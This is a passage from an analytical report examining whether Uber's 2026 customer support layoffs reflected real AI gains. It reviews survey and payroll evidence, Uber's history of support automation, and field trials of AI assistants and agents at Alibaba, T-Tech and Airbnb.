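The autumn survey also found that 91% of leaders were under pressure from executives to introduce AI. This is relevant to the AI washing charge because a manager under such pressure has a reason to describe an ordinary reorganisation as preparation for AI. Yethadka may or may not have been under that pressure.

The summer 2026 survey's most useful result for judging Uber's explanation is that only 4% of customer service organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*. Even if all of them were among the 21% that cut staff because of AI, at least 17% of organisations made such cuts without getting the return they expected. That is about four in five of those that made cuts. This calculation assumes that Gartner based both percentages on the same 275 answers. The result doesn't show that the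 AI had failed, because an organisation can miss an ambitious target and still need fewer people. But it does support Ross's broader point that companies often cut support staff before AI has delivered what they wanted.

Some companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI. In December, *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on Gartner research indicating that many companies fund AI projects by reducing their workforce. CX Dive had described the same practice in July, and Uber's executives had described a similar trade-off in May, but with hiring rather than layoffs.

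Gartner's surveys rely on what managers report, which is an obvious weakness. A manager who says that AI caused a reduction is giving the same kind of explanation as Uber's spokesperson, only anonymously. Anonymous managers have no reason to impress investors, but they may still want to justify an expensive project. Gartner also asked only about support workers, while Uber's 10% cut may have come largely from other staff in the division.

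### Counts of job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted American figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which totals the job cuts US-based employers announce each month and records their stated reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, 41% lower than in the same months of 2025. Employers' hiring plans rose by 36%.

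By contrast, cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from a year earlier to 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the Challenger figures. They made up 21% of all announced cuts. The increase implies that employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in the same period of 2025, or just under 5% of the total. AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell by half, with government cuts down 92%.

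The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. The increase came from announcements by a few large companies, not from a sudden improvement in AI's ability to replace workers, and some of those announcements described plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The count therefore measures when companies announce plans and how they explain them, and the jobs may disappear years later or not at all.

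Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for job cuts and tying it to long-term plans for how they work (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Even in November, employers attributed more cuts to market and economic conditions (33%) than to AI (28%).

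An employer's stated reason does not establish the cause of a layoff. Employers may cite AI because it is a more flattering explanation than weak sales or too many managers, which would make a count of layoffs attributed to AI too high. The count could also be too low, because an employer that fears bad publicity may not mention AI, and one that stops replacing people who resign has no layoff to announce. Uber gave AI as a reason for only one of its three similar cuts in 2026.

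It's unclear whether Challenger's figures include the July cut, because Uber gave only a percentage, not a number of jobs. Challenger could have used the 41 layoffs in the California notices, but that would understate the cut. Blumenfeld sorts job cuts by industry and state, and support workers are spread across nearly every industry, so the totals don't show how many of the 142,393 jobs were in customer service. They do show that Uber's explanation was common in 2026, and by July a company that wanted to cut jobs had many examples to follow.

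### Payroll records of customer service jobs

Payroll records count who is employed, so studies based on them do not depend on employers' explanations. The best-known such study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which updates work they first published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and followed employment in each group by age.

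They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both had started at 100, the exposed jobs would have ended at 89 and the rest at 110, which is a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it has widened. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

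Customer service representatives are in the group most exposed to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, provides the most direct evidence available on American support workers. Its October 2026 update describes "noticeable declines" in employment among those aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, without giving a percentage, and growth in every older group. The growth among older workers is evidence against the idea that AI is already pushing people of all ages out of the occupation.

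The study may overstate job growth among older representatives because it follows only companies that stayed in ADP's records throughout, and companies that survive tend to grow. Total employment in its sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as national employment. A call-centre contractor that went bankrupt would drop out of the sample, though a company that closed its call centre but remained in business would not. The records also leave out jobs in other countries, such as those at Uber's Manila centre.

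Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline came from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from more of them leaving or being dismissed. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. If AI is behind the decline, it has so far mainly affected people who never got hired. Uber's hiring slowdown in May resembles that pattern more closely than its July layoffs do.

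Companies may still be dismissing some people because of AI. The three economists cite research by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California. Uber's 41 known layoffs were also in California and probably involved central staff. The state-wide pattern makes an AI-related layoff of office staff less unusual than it would seem from the national payroll figures, but it can't explain why one company dismissed 41 people.

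The study offers some evidence that AI is to blame. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and customer service ranks among the highest of these in recent usage data. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI more as a collaborator. Interest rates explain the gap poorly, since it was almost the same after the researchers allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to them. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper based on government records, attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment to changes in monetary policy, but found no evidence that these changes explained the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed firms.

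Education is a more serious problem. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference was about 9 points and only marginally significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

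The result is also much weaker outside ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only about 2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) said they could not yet tell how much of the pattern AI had caused.

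So the payroll evidence gives limited support to either side of the AI washing argument. It makes it plausible that AI is reducing demand for new support workers, as Uber's finance chief said he expected. It gives less reason to think that a typical company in mid-2026 was dismissing experienced support workers because software had taken over their jobs.

### Forrester's forecast for 2030

Forrester predicts that AI will cut the customer service workforce in half by 2030, CX Dive reported in its article on Uber. The forecast rests on a judgment about which work AI can do, and Forrester expects the largest reductions in contact centres that handle simple enquiries, because AI deals with those well. Leggett, who works for Forrester, is sceptical about current layoffs, but her view is compatible with the forecast because companies may be blaming AI now for job cuts that it will cause later.

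Halving a workforce between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 would require cutting it by about 14% a year. Gartner's summer survey implies that AI had reduced the average organisation's support staff by about 3.5%, so cuts would have to be much faster. That is possible if AI keeps improving and companies finish the kind of clean-up Leggett described. Past staffing figures are a poor guide to the effects of a technology that changes this quickly. Managers' expectations are also unreliable, because managers have expected much larger cuts than they have made.

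In February, Gartner (2026) made what sounds like the opposite forecast, that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. Emily Potosky, one of its research directors, argued that AI was not mature enough to replace the expertise, empathy and judgment of human support workers. Leggett also expects some companies to rehire, and gave the payments company Klarna as her example. Gartner's forecast and the earlier one could both come true, because a company that dismisses 100 people and rehires 30 still has a smaller workforce. Potosky was also judging the AI of early 2026, so her assessment of it could soon be out of date.

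Customers' preferences may slow the move to AI support. In an early 2025 Gartner survey of 5,801 American customers, 54% trusted human support workers more than AI for product recommendations, while 32% trusted AI more. But people may care less about who answers when they only want a refund for a cancelled ride, and much of Uber's support involves problems like that.

Uber's trips are also growing. If they kept rising by about 17% a year, roughly the recent rate, they would double between mid-2026 and the end of 2030. If Uber had halved its support workforce by then, each remaining worker would have to cover four times as many trips.

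## How AI is used in Uber's customer support

The number of support workers Uber needs depends partly on how many contacts its software can resolve and how much time it saves workers on the rest. Uber's engineers have described the older systems in detail and published the results of a large randomised test. They have published much less about the newer AI agents, which matter more for the July cut.

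### Menus and fixed rules

Uber first automated support without AI. In an engineering post from about 2017, Uber said that customers who wrote their own messages often left out details, and support workers had to ask for them. So Uber made customers choose from a menu of issue types in the app or on its help site. It also built an internal platform that showed support workers the trip in question, which it said made resolution 55% faster.

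Some contacts then stopped reaching support workers. In late 2015 many riders were writing to ask what rating drivers had given them, and Uber let them look it up in the app. If a rider disputed a cancellation fee, the app asked for a reason and decided whether to refund the fee by checking the trip against fixed rules, such as whether the driver had failed to reach the pickup point after a long wait.

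When Uber settles a support contact without a human, it may be using simple rules that are about ten years old rather than a language model. If Uber ever publishes an "automation rate", it could include contacts settled by those rules.

### COTA

Uber's first well-documented use of machine learning in customer support was a tool that helped support workers but did not answer customers itself. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes this tool, the Customer Obsession Ticket Assistant. Uber was receiving hundreds of thousands of contacts a day. For each one, a worker had to pick from thousands of contact types in a menu seven levels deep, and then from thousands of reply templates. COTA suggested three contact types and three replies, and the worker chose.

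The first version turned each message into about 200 numbers representing its topics, such as refunds or ratings. It did the same for past contacts of every type and measured how closely the new message resembled each type. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then ranked the options using these similarities and data about the trip and the customer.

The second version was a neural network that learned directly from the text and the trip data. It predicted the contact type one menu level at a time, so its wrong predictions tended to be near the right type in the menu, where a worker could correct them with a click. It also used the predicted contact type when selecting a reply, which raised the share of contacts with both the type and the reply correct from 40% to 53%.

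The researchers trained the models on about 2.8 million past contacts. The second version included the right contact type among its three suggestions 73% of the time, and the right reply 75% of the time. Those suggestions are useful to a person who can ignore the bad ones. But the model's first choices for contact type and reply were both right only about half the time, so it would have given many customers a wrong answer if it had replied on its own.

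Uber then tested COTA on English-language contacts. It randomly assigned thousands of support workers to see the suggestions or to work as before, and compared how long they took and how customers rated them in surveys. Workers who saw the suggestions spent about 10% less time on each contact. If COTA had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 100 million tests. Customer satisfaction stayed the same or rose slightly. Molino and colleagues did not specify which version of COTA the workers used.

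This is the best evidence Uber has published that AI saves labour in its support network. A worker who spends 10% less time on each contact can handle about 11% more contacts in a shift. Uber was growing quickly in 2018, so a gain of that size would more likely have reduced hiring than led to layoffs.

COTA did worse on rare contact types because it had fewer examples to learn from. As one remedy, Uber's researchers proposed removing contact types and reply templates that nobody used. They had therefore linked cluttered support material to weaker automation eight years before the July memo.

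### The move to live chat

From 2019 to early 2023, only 1% of Uber's support contacts went through live chat. In-app messages, which support workers did not answer in real time, made up 58%, and other live channels such as phone made up the remaining 41%. These figures are from *Building Scalable, Real-Time Chat to Improve Customer Experience*, an Uber engineering post that appears to date from February 2024.

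Uber wanted more support contacts to happen over chat because a support worker can handle several chats at once, which makes each contact cheaper than a phone call. Chat also allowed more automation. But the old chat system could not handle the volume. About 46% of the events that should have connected a customer to a support worker did not arrive in time. Workers sat idle while customers queued, and managers could not tell whether the cause was overstaffing or faulty software.

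The rebuilt system reduced that failure rate to about 0.45%, and chat grew to about 36% of the contacts that went to support workers. The shift to chat saves labour even without AI, so a fall in the number of support workers after 2023 would be poor evidence of AI's effect unless Uber also showed how much of the saving came from chat.

According to the post, Uber expected 40% of weekly contacts to be 1.5 million and 80% to be 3 million, which puts the total at about 3.75 million. Divided among the roughly 40,000 support workers cited on Writer's page, that is about 19 contacts each per working day. During a trial of the new chat system, about 2,000 workers handled 40,000 contacts a day, or 20 each. The similar rates suggest that the 3.75 million included only contacts that reached a human and excluded those settled by software.

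### Summaries for support workers

By July 2024 Uber was using language models to summarise conversations for its support workers. When a chatbot passed a customer to a human, the worker received a short summary of the problem and the customer's mood. The models also summarised the contact afterwards, which reduced the time workers spent writing summaries by 80%. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) reports that 97% of the summaries were useful and that workers replied to customers six seconds faster. It does not identify who judged the summaries' usefulness.

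A six-second gain per contact would save each worker only two minutes over a day of 20 contacts, or somewhat more if it applied to every message in a conversation. The saving on written summaries could be larger, but Uber did not say how long they took before.

The post's count of summaries doesn't match its traffic figures. Uber wrote that it was producing about 20 million summaries a week through its GenAI Gateway, the internal service that connects its software to language models. But it also wrote that the gateway handled 16 million requests a month in total, for close to 30 teams, with a peak of 25 a second. Even at that peak rate all week, the gateway would handle only about 15 million requests. Either the weekly figure is a mistake or Uber was counting several summaries per request.

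Uber has not announced that it retired COTA. It added the summarising feature to an internal service that already supplied older machine learning models to its support software, so language models extended the earlier tools at first, though they may have replaced them later.

### Zero touch and one touch

In January 2025 Hadley Ferguson, who ran the content team in community operations, told Karpis about two ways of using AI in support. In "zero touch", AI resolves a contact, such as a simple payment or account concern, without a human. In "one touch", AI gathers the facts first so that a support worker can go straight to a solution without questioning the customer.

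One touch shortens each contact, as COTA did, but every contact still needs a person, so a company that uses it for almost everything can still need a large support workforce. With zero touch, support workers don't handle the contact at all.

A month later, Jai Malkani, who led product development for Uber's support technology, gave more examples of the one-touch kind in OpenAI's *Uber enables outstanding on-demand experiences with AI* (2025). He said AI was summarising conversations, automating investigations, suggesting sympathetic replies, and turning complicated policies into routines for support workers to follow. OpenAI sells models to Uber and published the interview as marketing, so it had no reason to dwell on failures. Neither Ferguson nor Malkani said what share of contacts fell under each mode.

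### A missing item, step by step

Suppose a customer in Leeds orders two curries through Uber Eats, Uber's food delivery service, and only one arrives. Uber's engineers and managers have described several of the steps an AI agent would take to handle the complaint, but the company has not published a full account. Descriptions of similar systems elsewhere can fill in the other steps.

The agent first has to work out what is wrong. The customer may have chosen "missing item" from the menu, or typed a message reporting two problems, such as one missing curry and one cold one. Uber's 2024 post includes a sample instruction for a language model to identify every issue in a conversation and the feeling attached to each, though the instruction was meant to produce a summary for a support worker.

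The agent then needs Uber's policy on missing items. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents and gives the relevant passages to the language model, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at the home rental company Airbnb. Airbnb's AI agent typically runs about five searches per contact, opens six articles and drafts instructions for a support worker. It must quote its evidence word for word, and ordinary code rejects any quotation that does not appear in the source.

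Uber has mostly described retrieval as something it plans to use. Peter Tu, who worked on support content with Ferguson, said on Writer's page that the team was adopting Writer's version of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to help employees find information. The duties in Uber's October job advertisement, *Staff ML Engineer, Generative AI* (2026), include building "next-generation" retrieval for an AI agent that answers customers.

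Next the agent checks the order. It might look up what the customer paid for, whether the restaurant marked a curry as out of stock, and whether Uber has already refunded it. Malkani described a similar process for a wrong item, in which AI analyses the customer's photos, follows the item through the order and works out where the mistake happened. Order records would matter more for a missing item, since a photo of one curry does not prove that the other never came.

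Those records are spread over Uber's internal software, which consists of more than 10,000 services. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an account of a 2026 conference talk by two of Uber's managers, explains how AI agents reach the records. Uber built a gateway based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. A language model converts each service's technical definition into a description that an AI agent can use, and the team that owns the service decides what to expose. Uber's AI agents for customer support run on this system.

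The least documented step is how the agent chooses between a refund, a replacement and a refusal. Companies commonly write these policies as procedures with explicit conditions. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for support software, each stage of a procedure lists its steps, the tools it needs, and the condition that must be met before the software uses each tool. For the curry, the condition for a refund might be that the order was delivered less than two days ago and cost less than a certain amount. The language model interprets the complaint, and the fixed condition limits how much money the model can give away.

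Uber used fixed rules like these for cancellation fees, but it is now moving some decisions to the model. In August 2026 Uber told investors that it was deploying AI agents that reason through problems "rather than relying on predefined workflows". It did not say which limits remained. The AI agent it gave as an example settles only "eligible" fare disputes, so some rule still determines which disputes the agent may handle.

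The agent has to change a record to issue a refund, which is riskier than reading one. Uber's gateway blocks AI agents from making changes in critical services and logs the requests it lets through. A refund tool would presumably need specific permission. Malkani said only that "we can process refunds or reorders more efficiently", which could mean a person still approves them. The fare-dispute agent is better evidence that Uber lets software make a payment decision.

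Afterwards, the agent records what it did. Uber has documented the gateway's logs and the automatic summaries of contacts. The next support worker or AI agent would see from the record that the customer has already received a refund for the curry.

If the agent can't resolve a customer's problem, it should escalate it to a human with a summary, as Uber's chatbots were doing in 2024. Uber has not published the conditions for escalation. They matter because escalating too rarely leaves customers without the help they need, while escalating too often saves little work. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reported on an AI agent in a regulated business that questions customers and directs them to the right team. More than 90% of its handovers were justified, and it handed over more than 90% of the customers who needed it. If 200 of 1,000 customers needed a human, handing over 90% of them would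 leave 20 without one.

In one touch, the AI agent would stop after checking the order, and a support worker would make the decision. By early 2025, Uber had described the steps up to that point most fully. Zero touch also depends on the agent making the decision and issuing the refund, the steps Uber has said the least about.

### What fragmented processes break

Yethadka warned that Uber could not scale AI on fragmented processes. The missing curry case shows fairly precisely what this means technically, because different kinds of fragmentation break different steps.

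Retrieval is unreliable when policies conflict. For example, one saved reply might promise a refund for any missing item, while an older one requires a photo. An experienced support worker knows which one to ignore. Tu called this kind of information "tribal knowledge" and said it was hard to consolidate. An AI agent that finds both replies can't reliably choose between them unless the documents show which is current, so it may refund one customer and refuse another with the same complaint.

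Such conflicts could occur in many places. Ferguson said on Writer's page that her team created more than one million saved replies and had over 50,000 help articles. Uber's earlier design probably contributed, because it let local teams customise help forms and articles by city, country and region. Uber's post from about 2017 presented this as an advantage. The customisation helped customers find local answers, but it also produced many versions of the same policy.

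The Airbnb experiment shows that even a good AI agent depends on the documents it searches. Bako and colleagues tested their agent on 132 real contacts. A second language model, used as a judge, rated the agent's instructions as matching those approved by experienced staff in 131 of them. But in 22 cases the quotations the agent found were not enough to support the full procedure, which the researchers attributed to content missing from the articles, not to the search or the writing. Airbnb's library was well kept and had only 2,881 articles, so a larger, messier one would probably cause more failures.

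An AI agent can't reliably check an order if it lacks access to some of the databases that hold the relevant records. Without earlier refunds, it may refund the same item twice, and without the restaurant's records, it may attribute a missing dish to the courier when the kitchen never made it. Before Uber built its gateway, each team connected its AI agents to internal services in its own way, which produced hundreds of one-off connections that other teams couldn't reuse.

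In 2024, Uber's software replaced names with numbered placeholders before sending text to outside suppliers' models, to protect privacy. The same name could get a different number in another document, so the system sometimes retrieved the wrong text. Uber was considering greater use of models it hosts itself, which do not need this protection.

Support decisions and the wording of replies depend on rules that differ by country. Ferguson called the United Kingdom very highly regulated for Uber, and her team loaded legal and style guides for different markets into Writer's software so that new articles would follow them. But in January 2025 she told Karpis that staff were still checking by hand that legally approved wording about drivers and couriers was consistent across states and countries. The software apparently helped more with new text than with errors in the existing library. An AI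 agent that applied an American refund rule in the United Kingdom could repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

Yethadka's technical claim is therefore sound, and her division had been working on the problem for about three years. Ferguson also said in that interview that her organisation was planning the technology it would need up to 2027 to serve both humans and AI. The work was plausibly unfinished in July 2026.

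Uber did not necessarily have to cut jobs to fix it. Uber made its internal services accessible through a shared gateway and left the teams that owned them in charge. AI can also do some of the tidying. At Airbnb, a language model built an index of about 2,700 pages from the existing articles and combined procedures scattered across several of them. A stronger model then checked every link and found about 4% of them faulty. People would still have to choose between conflicting policies.

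### How far deployment had gone

Uber's job advertisements suggest that its AI agent is unfinished. In October 2026, Uber advertised for an engineer to build and expand "an autonomous support agent that resolves customer issues end-to-end" and wrote, "We are still at an early stage". The engineer would design how the agent plans, remembers and follows policy, and set up tests of its accuracy, safety and cost. Uber preferred candidates with experience of gradual releases and "kill-switches", which let a company turn off a faulty system quickly.

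The phrase "early stage" may be out of date. Uber used the same text in an advertisement on 21 January, in its *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Core Services Eng (GenAI)* (2026) on 19 June, and again on 28 July, six days after the job cuts. Recruiters often reuse old descriptions, so the agent may have improved a good deal between January and October without anyone changing the sentence. The advertisements do show that Uber was still hiring senior engineers for basic parts of the system after it cut support jobs.

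Uber had nevertheless begun using some AI support tools with customers. In an undated advertisement for its GenAI Manual Evaluations team, Uber described people who review real conversations between these tools and drivers, riders and merchants. Uber uses the reviews to guide changes to the tools as it extends them "to a larger audience".

According to the conference talk, AI agents at Uber were carrying out about 60,000 tasks a week across all purposes. Even if every task had been a support contact, the total would have been only about 1.6% of the 3.75 million weekly contacts implied by Uber's chat post. Many of the tasks must have been something else, since employees were also using agents for their own work.

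This comparison could be misleading. The 60,000 figure may exclude agents that talk to customers, and it would exclude simple chatbots that use none of these tools. Use was also growing fast. Axios reported a 9.4-fold increase in agent requests, but even if tasks grew as much, they would equal only about 15% of the older contact volume, and trips have increased since then. Unless the count omits most customer-facing agents, Uber's AI agents were probably resolving a small share of contacts when the managers gave their talk.

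### Voice, languages and quality checks

Phone calls are harder for AI to take over than written messages because the software has to understand speech and respond without long pauses. Uber asked for experience with voice agents and listed real-time voice among the things to develop in *Sr. Staff Engineer (Conversational/Voice AI)*, another undated advertisement for work on the autonomous agent. Uber has not announced that such an agent answers its support calls. A voice agent would matter less if Uber succeeded in moving callers to chat, where a text-based agent can already work.

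Slow replies may also be a problem for text. Airbnb's experimental agent took about 90 seconds per contact, compared with eight or nine seconds for the assistant the company already used. That delay is acceptable when the agent prepares instructions for a support worker, but a customer waiting in a chat might give up.

Language also limits what the AI can handle. Uber confined its fare-dispute example to English-speaking markets, and the advertisements list multilingual support as work still to be done. An agent that works only in English could explain why there are fewer jobs in some of Uber's centres, perhaps including Manila, but it would be little help with a complaint in Portuguese from Brazil, Uber's busiest market by number of trips.

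The evaluation team checks whether the AI's answers are accurate, follow current policy and read properly in translation. Reviewers look for problems that could cost Uber money or harm customers, and pass them to the engineers. The job in Phoenix paid $21.70 an hour. The AI has created this new work for people, though a team that samples conversations can be much smaller than one that answers all of them. Uber has not published the team's size or the error rates it finds.

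### The missing resolution rate

The most useful number for judging the July cut would be the share of contacts that AI resolves without a human and that customers do not raise again. Uber has not published this figure for any channel or type of contact. It also has not published the share of AI conversations that are escalated, or how often its agents wrongly grant or refuse a refund.

Uber almost certainly has some of these figures. Malkani said in 2025 that the company tracks automation rates, resolution speed and customer experience scores, and runs controlled experiments comparing AI-assisted work with the older process. Uber published the results of one such experiment in 2018 but has not done so for its AI agents, possibly because the results are commercially sensitive or not yet impressive.

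An automation rate alone would not be enough to connect AI with the loss of support jobs. It may include customers who give up on a chatbot and riders who get a cancellation fee back under the old fixed rules. Uber would need to show how many contacts per trip reached a human before and after it introduced the AI agents, and how long those contacts took. Their length matters because the contacts left for humans are likely to be harder. If AI settled 20% of contacts but the rest took 25% longer on average, support workers would have as much to do as before.

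## Experiments and tests of AI in customer service

Uber has not published a resolution rate for its AI agents, so the best evidence of what such software can do comes from experiments at other companies. Some companies tested assistants that help support workers, as in Uber's "one touch", while others tested AI agents that answer customers themselves, as in "zero touch". Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe AI agents that answer customers alone, hand over to a human when their confidence is low, and can also work alongside support staff.

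### An assistant for 5,172 support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on AI assistants. It covers 5,172 support workers for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the workers were in the Philippines and some worked for outsourcing firms, so the workforce resembled Uber's. Their customer contacts were harder than a typical complaint about a ride or a meal, and took about 40 minutes each.

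The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Its developer trained it further on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and followed 38% of them on average.

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once because only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. Members of the same team therefore started at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, according to Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in the near-final manuscript of the same paper. The researchers compared the change in each worker's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among workers who did not have it.

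Managers chose who started first, which could bias the comparison if they favoured their strongest staff. But the gains in speed were almost the same when the researchers used each team's starting date instead of each worker's. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, though the researchers had no data on which workers were in its control group.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more contacts per hour. They finished each chat about 9% sooner and handled more chats at the same time. The share of chats they resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Many reports still quote a gain of 14%, which comes from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond.

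The gains varied widely by skill level. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more contacts per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and a slight drop in quality. New workers with the assistant were as productive after two months as those without it were after more than six. Some of the improvement came from learning, because workers who had used the assistant for a few months stayed faster during outages, when it gave no suggestions.

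Customers also treated the workers better. Their messages became more positive, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%, from about 6% of chats. Among workers with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving fell from 25% to about 15%. This result is less certain than the one on productivity, because the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the company could handle the same contacts with 12% fewer hours of work. (A 15% gain in output implies 13% fewer hours, and the 12% figure fits the older estimate of a 14% gain better.) The researchers had no data on whether the company employed fewer people. The assistant is also several generations old, so one in 2026 might raise output by more than 15%.

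### An assistant at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer assistant on work much closer to Uber's. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave randomly chosen support workers an assistant for chats about refunds, returns and other problems with orders. At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a solution, which the worker could use or ignore.

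Workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. A company that judged the assistant by ratings alone would therefore overestimate its value, because it did not resolve more problems.

When the workers with the highest ratings before the trial used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers contacted support again. These workers handled several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that using the assistant led them to spend longer away from each chat and reply more slowly in its later stages. Over-reliance on the AI probably doesn't explain the decline, since these workers used it less than others did.

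Both studies suggest that AI assistants reduce the advantage of experience. This gives companies a reason to employ more beginners, yet the payroll studies found fewer young people in customer service. Companies may need fewer beginners when each one learns faster, or they may have automated the simple requests that beginners used to handle.

### A supervised AI agent at Alibaba

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a 17-day trial of an AI agent that chatted with customers itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the trial in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 support workers to supervise the agent while continuing with their other chats. The rest handled all their chats themselves.

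The AI agent took only standard problems that Alibaba had classified as suitable, which made up about 6% of chats. A worker could take over at any time, and monitoring software escalated a chat when the agent could not handle the problem or the customer seemed frustrated. The agent finished 35% of the 11,069 chats it handled without an escalation, or about 2% of all the chats these workers received.

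Suitable chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days did not rise significantly in the main daily analysis, but they did in an hourly one, so it is uncertain whether the AI agent resolved problems as well as people did.

The researchers also compared each type of outcome with similar chats that humans handled from start to finish. The table shows their duration estimates as ordinary percentages, converted from a logarithmic scale.

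| What happened in the AI agent's chat | Share of its chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No significant change |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
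| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (weak evidence) |

These comparisons are less reliable than the randomised one. An angry customer would probably have given a human a poor rating too, so the AI agent may not have caused all of the low ratings in the frustrated group. The first row is more striking because customers rated chats that the agent finished alone much lower, even though those chats were probably easier than average. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent communicated, since they were no more likely to come back.

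Software usually escalated frustrated customers late in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalations. Workers who stepped in on their own judgment did so earlier. A company that dismisses experienced staff could therefore lose people who notice when a chat is going wrong.

The supervisors also did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points, and the supervisors switched away from them less often. Across all chats, duration fell by only 3%, and ratings and repeat contacts did not change significantly. These results could not have justified a 10% cut in staff, but the AI agent dates from two years before Uber's layoffs.

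### AI agents at T-Tech

Two newer trials at the Russian technology company T-Tech produced much larger savings. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that handles tasks such as account checks and credit requests in the same software the support workers use.

T-Tech first recorded what workers clicked and wrote, and trained a language model to predict the next action. Workers then approved or corrected its proposals. T-Tech used these decisions to train another model to estimate how likely a proposed action was to be right. The AI agent acts alone only when this estimate is high enough, and otherwise passes the decision to a worker. During the approval stage, workers accepted 87% of the proposed clicks but only 51% of the proposed messages to customers.

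T-Tech compared this system with human-only support in a seven-day test with about 15,500 customers in each group. The AI agent completed 45% of sessions without a worker, but that includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, and some of those customers may have given up. Workers' active time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. Reviewers who did not know which group a case came from found no significant difference in correctness. Borovkov and colleagues wrote that T-Tech wanted to support more customers with the system and did not intend it to reduce headcount.

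*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different T-Tech agent, which answers questions about rewards for inviting friends. The agent can look up rules and customer records but cannot change anything. T-Tech compared it with an older scripted chatbot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

| Result | Scripted chatbot | AI agent |
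|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who asked for a human | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction, out of five | 4.45 | 4.38 (not a significant difference) |
| Conversations with an error, in expert reviews | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Support workers' time per customer | 134 seconds | 93 seconds |

The 80.8% includes some conversations after which the customer came back, so a stricter resolution rate would be lower. If the repeat-contact figure covers all conversations, the AI agent closed between 52% and 71% of them without a human and without the customer making contact again within two days. The range is wide because the returning customers could have come from the automated conversations or from the others.

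The agent's performance held up for about five weeks after T-Tech put it into regular use. It closed 84% to 88% of conversations without a human, though experts found errors in about 12% of the conversations they reviewed. Average satisfaction was about 4.1, lower than in the trial, but the mix of customers may have changed.

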